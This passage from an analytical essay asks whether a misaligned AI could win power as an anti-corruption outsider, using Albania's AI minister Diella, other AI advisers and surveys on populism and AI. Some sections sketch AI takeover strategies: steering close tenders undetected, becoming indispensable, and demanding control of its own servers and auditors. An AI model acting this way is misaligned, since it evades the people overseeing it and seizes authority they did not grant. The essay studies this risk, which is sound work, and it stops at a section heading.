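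Corruption wasn't his main subject, either. He had defended the founder of a huge pyramid scheme and a businessman whom the United States accused of money laundering, which would be an awkward record for an anti-corruption candidate. Michigan Public's *Colombia Election* (2026) reports that security was voters' top concern, and he promised to bomb guerrilla camps and build ten "mega prisons". Even a well-funded AI with no history of bribery might have had trouble competing with that security platform.

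## AI ministers and advisers appointed against corruption

AI-fronted candidates have nearly always lost, but an AI can get a government title without winning any votes. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, added an AI system called Diella to his cabinet and said it would end corruption in public contracts. Diella had no following of its own, so its case shows how much authority an AI gets when a politician appoints it.

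### From website assistant to cabinet minister

The Albanian government launched Diella, whose name means "sun", in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where people apply for permits, certificates and most other public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which reports directly to the prime minister, built it with Microsoft. Anliker, a reporter for the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, writes that Diella first guided people through online procedures and a few months later gained a voice and an animated figure of a woman in the traditional dress of northern Albania.

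Rama won a fourth term in May 2025, and on September 11 he told an assembly of his Socialist Party that he was promoting Diella. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes his promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". Diella would assess every bid independently and objectively. Rama said decisions on tenders would be taken out of the ministries step by step.

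Tirana Times calls procurement one of Albania's most scandal-prone sectors, with years of alleged kickbacks and favoritism in contracts for roads, hospitals and energy projects. In annual surveys by the Institute for Democracy and Mediation, a Tirana think tank, large majorities have said that corruption is widespread among both minor and senior officials. Political parties are among the least trusted institutions in these surveys, while NATO, the European Union and the United Nations are among the most trusted.

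Premise 1 therefore holds in Albania about as well as anywhere, and the trust in foreign bodies suggests that some Albanians want an arbiter from outside national politics. But voters had just given Rama's party, which had been in power for 12 years, 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. Many Albanians evidently think officials are corrupt and still prefer this government to the alternative.

No published survey seems to have asked Albanians whether they trust Diella itself. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that Diella had helped people with about a million inquiries and documents. This heavy use is weak evidence of trust, because the government had closed most in-person service counters in 2022 and people who needed a certificate had little choice about using the website.

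### The speech and the constitution

On September 18, 2025, Diella's avatar gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens. It said the constitution refers to duties, accountability and transparency, not to "chromosomes" or "flesh or blood". It also said it had no citizenship, but no personal ambition or interests either. This is an almost purely technocratic appeal, although government staff presumably wrote the speech.

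Opposition lawmakers banged on their desks until the speaker cut the session short after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's program, which passed with 82 votes. According to Semini, they believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, but only citizens are eligible. Sali Berisha, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called Diella's appointment unconstitutional and asked who would control Diella. The president's decree on the new government had already made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he has the formal authority that would normally go with Diella's title.

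Although Diella had no interests of its own, Rama soon gave it a more partisan role. In October 2025 he told a conference in Berlin that it was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. The assistants would take notes on debates and suggest whom the members should counterattack.

The actor Anila Bisha took the Albanian government to court in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission to create Diella, its virtual minister. The government denied misusing her likeness, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

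### What Diella has done in procurement

Diella has done very little, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. There seems to be no publicly known tender that Diella decided. Nearly a year after the appointment, IntelliNews still described Diella's work on tenders as something that would happen eventually, and noted that the government had not fully explained how the oversight would work. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be open to audit.

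On November 17, 2026, Rama presented a new procurement system in which the Central Purchasing Operator plans and makes purchases for the ministries, with advice from the UN's procurement agency. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event, says that technology will support every stage while people continue to make the decisions.

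Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella and handle a number of procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama as hoping that once the two had much more control over the process, people would come to believe that the winners deserved to win. Losing bidders could check the records by hand, and a human would again make the decision.

Fourteen months after its appointment, Diella did not yet control procurement, and the government was describing it as a support tool. Keeping a human decision-maker may be wise, because it gives a losing bidder somebody to sue and makes the constitutional objection less pressing. But Diella therefore has no record to compare with that of human officials, so nobody can yet say whether it reduces corruption.

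Some outside assessments have been partly favorable. Alfapress's summary of *New York Times* reporting quotes an analysis that noted the impartiality of government procurement decisions but still judged Albania's record on construction and tourism contracts "problematic". Hoxhaj, an academic quoted in the same summary, said it was too early to tell.

### The investigation of Diella's makers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) announced that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were under house arrest. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reported that investigators accused the two of working with criminal intermediaries and people in law enforcement to control tenders and intimidate competitors. According to Koha, Rama responded that "we have to wait and see."

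By August 2026, prosecutors were accusing senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspected that somebody had kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews relayed these findings from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, and reported that more than €40 million in assets had been ordered seized.

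Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. At that point, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and the owners of two technology companies as suspects but had not indicted any of them, so no court had tested the evidence.

On August 26, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman and former environment ministry official whom SPAK accuses of leading the group. Agasi's lawyer says his client took no part in tenders and never touched the money, according to *Arrestimi i Ergys Agasit, flet avokati Maks Haxhia* (2026). Less than a month later, a court suspended the head of Albania's intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, and put her under house arrest. Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026) reports that investigators suspect she helped Agasi while he was on the run and may have passed him secret information.

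Hyseni has told investigators that Agasi collaborated with her service. Rama removed Hyseni from her post after the court's order, according to The Levant Files' *Albania’s Intelligence Chief Placed Under House Arrest as IT Contracts Probe Widens* (2026).

The High Court has meanwhile accepted an appeal by Karçanaj's lawyers and replaced her house arrest with orders to report to the judicial police twice a month and stay in the country. In early November 2026, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* still described her as under investigation. She reported again on November 17, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

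Critics had doubted AKSHI's independence before the arrests. The Albanian Mechanism, in *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, recalls that a former deputy prime minister, Arben Ahmetaj, called the agency "Rama's private playground". Ahmetaj is not a neutral witness, since he fell out with Rama and left Albania while facing a corruption investigation himself. The affair also doesn't show that Rama knew of any scheme. Hoxhaj pointed out that the government had not interfered with the investigation, and saw the exposure of the suspects as a good sign.

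That exposure came from human prosecutors at SPAK, which Albania set up after a 2016 judicial reform that the EU and the United States strongly supported. The prime minister doesn't appoint them. They have also pursued a former president, the mayor of Tirana and Rama's former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, who now faces trial in a separate case and has denied wrongdoing. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) links that case to about €400 million in public contracts. Albania's most visible progress against high-level corruption has so far come from these independent prosecutors, and its AI minister has not yet exposed anyone.

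### How to corrupt a tender without bribing the AI

An AI has no use for a cash bribe, but a corrupt group could often get what it wanted without bribing or tampering with the AI. Suppose that five companies could supply a computer system, at prices ranging from €8 million to €10 million. A criminal group controls the most expensive company and frightens the other four out of bidding. The AI receives one bid, correctly finds that the company is qualified and the price is within budget, and approves it. The state pays €2 million more than it would have paid the cheapest company.

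Officials could produce the same result by writing requirements that only one company meets, or by approving expensive changes after the contract is signed. A well-designed AI system could help with some of this. For example, it could flag every tender with a single bidder, a common warning sign, within seconds. Someone would still have to find out why the other companies didn't bid, and a kidnapping may be part of the reason in the case SPAK is investigating.

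The people who run the AI choose its data and instructions, and can decide which of its warnings reach anyone. Alfapress reports the worry that a corrupt developer could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence or supply it with inaccurate data. Nobody has shown that this happened to Diella. But an outside auditor who tested only the model might not notice that important records had been withheld, because the model could still work perfectly on the records it received.

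Outsiders may also gain access to an AI minister. In July 2022 a cyberattack that Albania and the United States blamed on Iran forced the Albanian government to take e-Albania, its website for documents such as birth certificates, offline. An AI that decided contracts worth billions would be a far more attractive target.

Rama's promise of "100%" clean tenders therefore depended on corruption happening mainly when somebody compares the bids. Having an AI compare the bids fairly would remove some opportunities for bribery and make the remaining ones more valuable.

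### Advisers, a board member and a detector

Other governments have given AI systems official positions, and Romania's "Ion" had the least power of these. In March 2023 the prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced it as an honorary adviser that would gather citizens' opinions from social media and report them to the government. It greeted him with a short speech about representing the people. The project resembled populism in promising to hear what the people want, but officials would have decided what to do about it. Ciucă left office three months later under a power-sharing deal, and little has come of Ion since.

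In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would analyze proposed decisions and give technical advice to the cabinet and to the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The country's rulers don't face competitive elections and didn't present the system as a remedy for their own corruption. It could still gain effective authority if ministers routinely accepted its advice, but the government publishes too little about its deliberations for outsiders to know whether they do.

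Kazakhstan went further, at least formally. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns much of the country's oil, uranium and rail industries, announced an AI board member called SKAI with its own vote. Developers trained it on the fund's internal documents and past board decisions. The human directors can outvote it, and the state, as the fund's owner, can change the board. SKAI may come closest to being an AI with formal authority, but it has only a small share of the votes, and a system trained on the board's past decisions might rarely vote differently from the other directors.

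China's Zero Trust system was given no government title but appears to have had the most effect. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies had built it to detect corrupt officials. It compared more than 150 government databases for signs such as unusual property transfers or payments for land, and could check satellite images to see whether officials had paid for a road that didn't exist. In trials covering 30 counties and cities, it had identified 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

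Several of the local governments then switched Zero Trust off. One researcher told the newspaper that officials might not feel comfortable with the new technology. The system's conclusions also came without an explanation, so human investigators had to build each case, which gave officials a reason they could defend for dropping it. These details come largely from one newspaper's interviews, and the total is hard to check.

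Zero Trust flagged thousands of officials for suspected corruption and was dropped by several counties, whereas Diella has flagged nobody and remains in the cabinet. Politicians have more reason to keep an anti-corruption system that improves their image than one that detects corruption.

In 2016 a group of volunteers in Brazil raised money online to build Rosie, a program that searched lawmakers' published expense claims for suspicious items, such as implausibly expensive meals. Rosie posted its findings on Twitter with a request for the public to check them. Lawmakers couldn't switch it off, because the volunteers owned it and it used public data.

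Rosie closely resembled the invented country's AI at the stage when that AI was publishing audits, and the Car Wash scandal had made Brazilians furious with politicians. But nobody seems to have seriously proposed that Rosie should govern, and Brazilians who wanted an outsider in 2018 voted for Jair Bolsonaro. Accurate audits alone did not make people want a machine in charge, though a modern system might inspire more devotion than Rosie, a narrow program that couldn't hold a conversation.

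### What appointment would offer an AI that wanted power

Diella is not evidence that voters will accept an AI as an outsider. Rama had been in office since 2013 and announced Diella after the election, so voters had no say on it. He benefited from Diella's clean image while he and an agency under him kept control of it. By the three questions for judging a clean-up, a Diella with real power would have looked bad from the start, because the agency choosing what Diella examined answered to the head of the government Diella was supposed to police.

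An AI seeking authority for itself through appointment would need to convince one politician instead of millions of voters, and the politician would have his own reasons to advertise its honesty. Rama, for example, wants Albania to join the EU by 2030, and appointing an AI minister brought him worldwide attention. Appointment is therefore closer to the route in AI 2027, where the AI wins over officials, than to a populist campaign.

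But an AI that relies on a patron can lose its position as easily as it got it. Ion faded from view after the prime minister who backed it left office, and Chinese counties dropped Zero Trust without any known public protest. Diella has no evident movement behind it either, and most Albanians might not object if Rama's successor removed it. Popular support would make such an AI politically riskier to dismiss.

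An appointed AI could also become too useful to dismiss. Albania's central purchasing body is a reasonable reform, because specialists usually buy better than dozens of separate offices. But ministries will do less of their own purchasing and may lose the staff who know how to do it. If Diella and Gjoni later handle most of the work, Rama's promise that people will make the final decision will mean much less, because those people may not be able to do the work without the system.

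Manual checks by losing bidders would mostly catch crude favoritism. Suppose the system ranks the bids in 1,000 tenders, and in 100 of them the two best bids are so close that an evaluator could defend either choice. A misaligned AI could give all 100 contracts to companies useful to its goals. Each losing bidder would inspect one file and find a reasonable decision. To see the pattern, somebody would need all 100 files and some idea of which companies the AI preferred.

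The AKSHI affair could strengthen an AI's case for more independence. Diella's defenders can truthfully say that the suspects are human and that the tenders under suspicion had nothing to do with its development. An ambitious AI could then argue that corrupt people had always been the weak point, and that it needed control of its own servers, data and auditors to be safe from them. An AI appointed by the incumbent government would then be starting to campaign as an outsider. Nobody has polled Albanians on this, and they might just as easily conclude that an AI can't be trusted more than the people who make it, which was roughly Berisha's point when he asked who would control Diella.

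Anti-corruption prosecutors, such as those at Albania's SPAK, can remove the corrupt people who operate an AI minister. But they look for bribes, and a misaligned AI might steer contracts toward its own goals without any bribes being paid.

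## Whether people who distrust politicians want AI instead

Premise 3 would be more plausible if people who distrust politicians were especially open to AI. Distrust gives people a reason to want someone else in charge, but they could choose a judge, a general or a comedian rather than an AI. The few studies that test the link find that people who distrust politicians in general are hardly more open to AI than anyone else. Dislike of a particular opponent seems to matter more.

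### German populists and AI

The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2021 survey of 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics*, asked them to rate six uses of AI from 1 to 5. The answers fell into three levels:

- **Administration:** AI carries out routine or complex administrative tasks.
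- **Assistance:** AI informs decisions in ministries or helps members of parliament decide.
- **Replacement:** AI makes decisions in place of politicians or runs for office, an item König based on the 2018 mayoral race in Tama.

König also measured how strongly each person supported five ideas of what democracy should be. Many respondents agreed with several of them.

| Conception of democracy | What it asks of politics | Link with support for replacing politicians |
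|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Let different views compete and let people keep challenging decisions | Lower support |
| Populist | Carry out the one true will of the people | Lower support |
| Technocratic | Let experts find the best policy | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Leave professional politicians to get on with governing | Higher support |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Give the majority whatever it currently wants | Higher support |

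Most scales of populist attitudes include hostility to the elite. König left it out and measured political discontent separately, through satisfaction with democracy, trust in five institutions, and a sense that politicians don't represent ordinary citizens. König could therefore tell whether people who accepted AI were angry at politicians or had a particular idea of democracy.

Anger had very little to do with whether people were open to replacing politicians with AI. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more open to it, as were people with low trust in institutions when König analyzed trust alone. König concludes that Germans are very unlikely to call for AI to rescue them if their trust in politics falls further.

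Few respondents wanted AI to govern. Only routine administrative work scored above the middle of the scale, and about 10 percent of respondents gave replacement an average of 3 or more. At the lower two levels, people's general optimism about AI mattered most, and their ideas about democracy made almost no difference. An AI that began by doing administrative work, as Diella did, could therefore win acceptance by being useful, whatever people thought of their politicians.

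König suggests that populists reject AI because a remote system that calculates the best answer doesn't fit their idea of carrying out the people's will. That objection applies to a technocratic AI. The survey didn't describe an AI that claimed to speak for the people, so populists might have viewed one more favorably. It is also surprising that technocratic views weren't linked to support for AI. König's explanation is that people who want experts in charge have human experts in mind.

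### What majoritarian relativists want

Suppose most residents of a city want a tram line in March, but by June they want a road instead. A populist would say that the people really want one of these and that somebody has misled them about the other. A majoritarian relativist would say that the tram was right in March and the road is right in June. On this view, there is no true popular will to discover, and a good government follows the majority as closely as it can.

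König (2022), in *Populismus versus majoritärer Relativismus*, used the same German survey to separate populism from majoritarian relativism. Two of the statements for majoritarian relativism were that politics should follow the current majority mood, whatever it is, and that it should be based more on what citizens think and feel, and less on party lines or on data and facts. People who agreed with these statements were more willing to let an AI decide, even though the second gives less weight to data.

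After controlling for discontent and other characteristics, König found that each extra point on the populism scale lowered the odds of accepting AI in place of politicians by about 36 percent, while each extra point of majoritarian relativism roughly doubled those odds. A person with a 10 percent chance of accepting AI would have about a 7 percent chance with one more point of populism, 19 percent with one more point of relativism, and 13 percent with one more point of each.

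The combined figure matters because the two outlooks often go together, with a correlation of 0.6. Only 3 percent of respondents were above average on populism and below average on both relativism and support for pluralism. Few of the voters an AI campaigned to would be purely populist, and it could appeal to the relativist views of many people who also talk about the will of the people.

Some of these people may already vote for populist parties. After König accounted for political discontent, majoritarian relativism still predicted support for the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD), but the populist idea of democracy no longer did. This doesn't show that AfD voters want AI to govern, because König did not report their views on AI separately.

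Of the two appeals an AI could make, "I carry out what you all vote for" suits majoritarian relativists well, as long as the AI changes course when the majority does. Gaitana's promoters in Colombia promised something close to this. But a misaligned AI would eventually want to defy the majority, and relativists would then have no reason to stay loyal to it.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

The Germans in König's survey answered more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few of them had talked to a capable AI system. Both of König's papers use that survey, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

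A Spanish project called AutoDemo has since studied similar questions with about 3,000 respondents. ECPS's *From Bots to Ballots* (2026) summarizes the results, which the political scientist Joan Font presented in March 2026. Spaniards also liked AI for routine administration and became more doubtful as it moved closer to political decisions. General attitudes toward AI again mattered most, and views about democracy mattered more when the AI would have more authority. People with authoritarian leanings were more willing to let AI make political decisions, and people who favored representative democracy were less willing. The summary gives no separate result for populists or for people who distrust politicians, so König's finding about them still lacks a replication.

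According to la Caixa Foundation, which funded the project, Spaniards ranked decision-making by AI last, behind elected representatives, citizen participation and experts. The researchers also simulated a participatory budget in which either a majority vote or an algorithm chose how to spend the money. Under both methods, participants' satisfaction depended mainly on whether they got the outcome they wanted. People who oppose AI decision-making in principle might therefore accept an AI whose decisions they liked, but those who lost out would not have that reason to accept it.

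*Democracy ex machina and democracy by the people*, by Marcos-Marne and Gil de Zuñiga, describes a panel study in Chile, Spain and the United States that compares attitudes toward AI in democratic institutions with populist and technocratic attitudes. Because the study follows the same people over time, it could help show whether populist attitudes change people's views of AI or the reverse. No results seem to be public yet.

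### When the other party is in charge

*Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) tested a narrower kind of distrust in an American experiment. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked about 2,500 people whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some respondents that a president of their own party had appointed Powell, and tell others that a president of the other party had.

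Respondents were more supportive of handing the decision to AI when they heard that the other party's president had appointed Powell. The researchers had expected this because AI can seem less partisan than an opponent, though people would still prefer someone from their own side to AI.

They estimate that coming to see Powell as the other side's appointee raised support for AI by "over 45%". This is a complier average causal effect, so it applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of what the survey told them, not to those who already saw him that way or were not persuaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information changed the view of 40 people in every 100, and average support among all 100 rose by 4 points on a 100-point scale. If the information affected support only by changing how people saw Powell, the whole rise came from those 40 people, whose support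 must have risen by an average of 10 points.

A conference abstract on the same experiment, by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern, gives the effect as 35 percent of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the public to being more favorable to AI than about 64 percent of it. The 45 percent estimate is therefore unlikely to mean a rise of 45 percentage points, and it doesn't mean that 45 percent of Americans want AI to set interest rates. The effect is sizable, but if most people started out firmly opposed, most would still be opposed afterward.

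Partisan support of this kind could disappear when the other party's appointee leaves. But supporters of both parties can think the same institution favors their opponents. In *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024) surveyed 5,205 American consumers and found that most Republicans thought the Fed favored Democrats, while most Democrats thought it favored Republicans. An AI that both sides considered neutral could gain support from both.

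An AI would have to stay out of politics to keep looking neutral. If it endorsed a party or denounced the whole political class, partisans might judge it as they judged Powell.

### Efficiency and the feeling of control

An AI could also lose support by governing. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how a country might process tax returns, decide welfare claims and assess defendants for bail. Each person read one description on each subject, producing 3,594 sets of answers. In some descriptions, people did the work, often slowly and inconsistently. In others, an AI did it faster and at lower cost, and most of these also included a serious drawback.

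In one version of the tax example, the authority had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find out why the AI was making mistakes on self-employed people's returns. In another, officials approved the AI's decisions without checking them, and the AI also handled the first round of objections. In a third, the manufacturer wouldn't reveal how the AI reached its decisions.

When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7 on a 7-point scale, but so did their sense of having lost control, from 4.1 to 4.5. When people also read about any of the drawbacks, trust fell to about 2.7 and the sense of lost control reached about 5.4.

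Overall, 49 percent of the answers called for less AI in government. Almost 59 percent of the answers came from people who had just read about a drawback, so the overall figure doesn't measure British opinion. Among those who had read about human officials, 45 percent wanted more AI. The experiment didn't test whether people who already distrusted politicians were keener on AI.

It does suggest that an AI in office could revive the grievance that helped it get there. One statement Wuttke and colleagues used to measure people's sense of lost control was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives. Populists say much the same about the elite. A human politician could use that complaint against an AI government, especially once people learned that the state could no longer manage without the AI.

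### A rival or the whole political class

König found that general discontent did little to increase support for AI, but DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that partisan distrust did increase it. These results are compatible because people who distrust all politicians may also distrust whoever builds and controls the AI, while those who mainly fear the other party may accept any decision-maker that doesn't belong to it.

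The difference could also come from how the studies were designed. Germans in 2021 considered AI as a replacement for politicians in general, while Americans in 2024 considered one technical decision that unelected officials already made. König measured attitudes people already held, whereas the American researchers randomly varied what people heard, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Nobody seems to have asked the same people whether they would choose an AI over a politician from their own party, over one from a rival party, and over a human outsider.

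The American respondents also had no option to replace Powell with someone from their own party, as voters in an election usually can. Partisan hostility may therefore most help an AI gain power by appointment, where neither side will accept the other's choice, such as at a central bank or in a dispute over electoral districts. But Spaniards in the AutoDemo survey were least willing to let AI oversee or conduct elections, even though a neutral referee might seem especially useful there.

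A runoff could help a human candidate fronting for an AI, much as it helped two very different outsiders against Sandra Torres in Guatemala. Against an opponent as unpopular as Torres, the candidate might win votes from people with no enthusiasm for AI.

### Survey answers and votes

Some surveys make AI look far more popular than König's does. In 2021, IE University in Spain reported that about half of Europeans, and about 45 percent of Germans, wanted to replace members of parliament with AI. But the university had asked whether to cut the number of national lawmakers and give their seats to an AI, and König points out that people may have said yes because they wanted fewer politicians. When König asked Germans, also in 2021, about AI making decisions in place of politicians, only about 10 percent expressed even lukewarm support. Distrust of politicians can therefore raise support for AI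 in a survey without making people want an AI in charge.

Survey respondents may approve of giving AI more power than the question suggests. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents approved of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in decisions and politicians 75 percent. If those weights worked like votes, an AI that sided with the minority of politicians would win whenever the majority was smaller than two-thirds.

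The same chapter notes that support for Tama's "AI mayor" fell in later elections. Most other AI-fronted candidates also did much worse than such surveys might suggest. Incerti found that surveys also exaggerate how much voters punish corruption, so the problem isn't limited to questions about AI.

Accepting an AI is also much easier than preferring it to every human candidate on the ballot. If 10 percent of voters found an AI acceptable and a quarter of them preferred it, it would get 2.5 percent of the vote.

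Survey answers could also underestimate support for an AI that works through a human front. Voters who liked the front's promises on taxes or crime wouldn't have to approve of AI in government, or even know that an AI was involved. König's 10 percent is therefore not an upper limit on the votes such a front could win.

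## Whether a company's AI can pass as an outsider

Voters who want an outsider may look at an AI system and see the company that sells it. This is an objection to premise 3, that citizens can accept an AI system as an outsider, and it has three steps:

1. Rich companies build the leading AI systems.
2. Voters who are angry at elites count those companies among the elite.
3. Those voters therefore won't accept the companies' AI systems as outsiders.

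Rich companies build the leading AI systems. There is good evidence that angry voters in the United States see those companies as part of the elite, and weaker evidence from other countries. Voters might still accept a company's AI as an outsider, because they have accepted billionaires as outsiders before.

### AI populism in the polls

In *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun defined "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public to enable layoffs and surveillance. Their opposition hardly depends on whether they find ChatGPT useful. Sun adds that many people lump the AI companies together as "Big Tech", so an AI might gain little from having a more responsible maker.

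American opinion fits much of this description. Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. Concern extends across both parties, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

Other polls measured anger or views of the people who run the companies. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Americans aged 14 to 29. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a sample of 1,572 people. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) draws partly on a poll of closely contested congressional districts, and Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026) reports on confidence in technology leaders.

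| Pollster and dates in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 24 to March 4 | Whether AI "makes me" angry (ages 14 to 29) | 31% agreed, up from 22% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac, March 19 to 23 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew, June 22 to 28 | Whether more AI in daily life makes people feel concerned or excited | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
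| Navigator, July | Whether AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite" | 65% agreed, 22% chose a more positive statement |
| Ipsos, October 9 to 13 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
| Pew, November | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest | 33% had confidence, the lowest of the groups in the survey |

The Navigator result supports the objection most directly, but its wording was loaded. Democratic polling firms run Navigator, and the statement also accused the executives of selling addictive products and manipulating politics. Someone who agreed with only one of these charges might have agreed with the whole statement. Navigator asked a more neutral question in April, when it had a national sample choose up to three industries with too much influence over politics. About 34 percent chose tech and AI companies, compared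 with 40 percent for oil and gas.

In the Gallup survey, 59 percent of young people who never use AI said it made them angry, compared with 18 percent of daily users. Anger among daily users had not changed significantly in a year, so most of the rise probably came from people who use AI less. Angry people may avoid AI, or using it may make people less angry. In either case, the users of an AI that millions of people consult would be much friendlier to it than the public as a whole. But the share of daily users who felt excited about AI had fallen by 18 points.

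### Data centers and jobs

Opposition has been most effective against data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. In November 2026, voters in thirteen states decided on local measures about them. Data centers lost almost everywhere, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports a count by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, which found that 44 of 47 restrictions passed, with 77 percent of about 266,000 votes in favor.

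Those voters were a tiny part of the national electorate, and many were deciding about a building near their homes. They could oppose it over noise, water or electricity bills without having any view of AI in government.

Candidates did, however, connect data centers to corruption. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) quotes an ad in which Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, accused his opponent of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. The ad turned a complaint about a local building into a charge against a distant elite, which is another example of Laclau's chain of equivalence. Politicians on opposite sides can make the same charge. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) names the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis, as leading opponents of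 data centers.

Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. That means little unless we know what share of winning Republicans had similar records, and voters often punish the president's party at midterm elections. Still, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by political groups with AI industry funding lost.

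A misaligned AI that wanted more computing power would have trouble running as an outsider, because the popular anti-elite position in much of the United States is now to stop building data centers. The AI would have to either oppose the data centers it needed or defend them even though they are very unpopular.

Fear for jobs is another source of hostility. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that the companies brought much of the hostility on themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Krugman also doubts that people are always this wary of new technology, since 71 percent of Americans in 2015 thought tech companies had a positive effect on the country.

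### Anger at elites or at AI

Some writers think the backlash against AI is mostly about who controls it. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant, who sees "AI populism" as ordinary populism and AI as the latest symbol of an unfair economy. The essay notes that people in China are much more positive about AI, and suggests that they trust their leaders to share the gains. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* similarly raises the possibility that AI has become a symbol of a society in which a few tech billionaires make the big decisions.

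If these writers are right, the objection is strong against a company's AI but much weaker against an AI that seems to have escaped its company. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking people about the same AI system under different owners. Some people also seem to dislike the idea of AI in power whoever owns it. In a survey that did not mention AI companies, for example, German populists were less willing than others to let AI replace politicians.

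Outside the United States, it is less clear that ordinary people resent technology companies more than the well-off do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between hypothetical rules for AI. Respondents generally preferred to have governments rather than technology firms regulate AI, but this preference was weaker among ordinary respondents than among those with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs. Brazilians slightly preferred to let the companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People who distrust their government may consider a foreign technology company the lesser evil.

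Even Americans have mixed feelings about AI. In a December 2025 Navigator survey, about 77 percent said they used AI, and 54 percent said they were comfortable using it. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 adults in which people thinking of their own experience gave almost the opposite answers to those thinking of society. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent used AI for research, but only 21 percent trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

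Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) said in May that if AI were a candidate, it would be losing in a landslide. But an NBC News poll in March had found AI less unpopular than the Democratic Party (Fortune, 2026), and the Democrats went on to win Senate seats in Ohio, Texas and South Carolina. An unpopular contender can win if voters are angrier at the other side, although the Democrats already had human candidates and loyal voters.

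Elected leaders have begun to campaign on the public's worries about AI. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) argues that elected governments should shape AI's future. An AI seeking votes would therefore face politicians who already claimed to be protecting people from it. But it could ask which humans would be in control. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his call for an agreement, and a populist could easily present such conversations as one elite consulting another.

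### How billionaires ran against the elite

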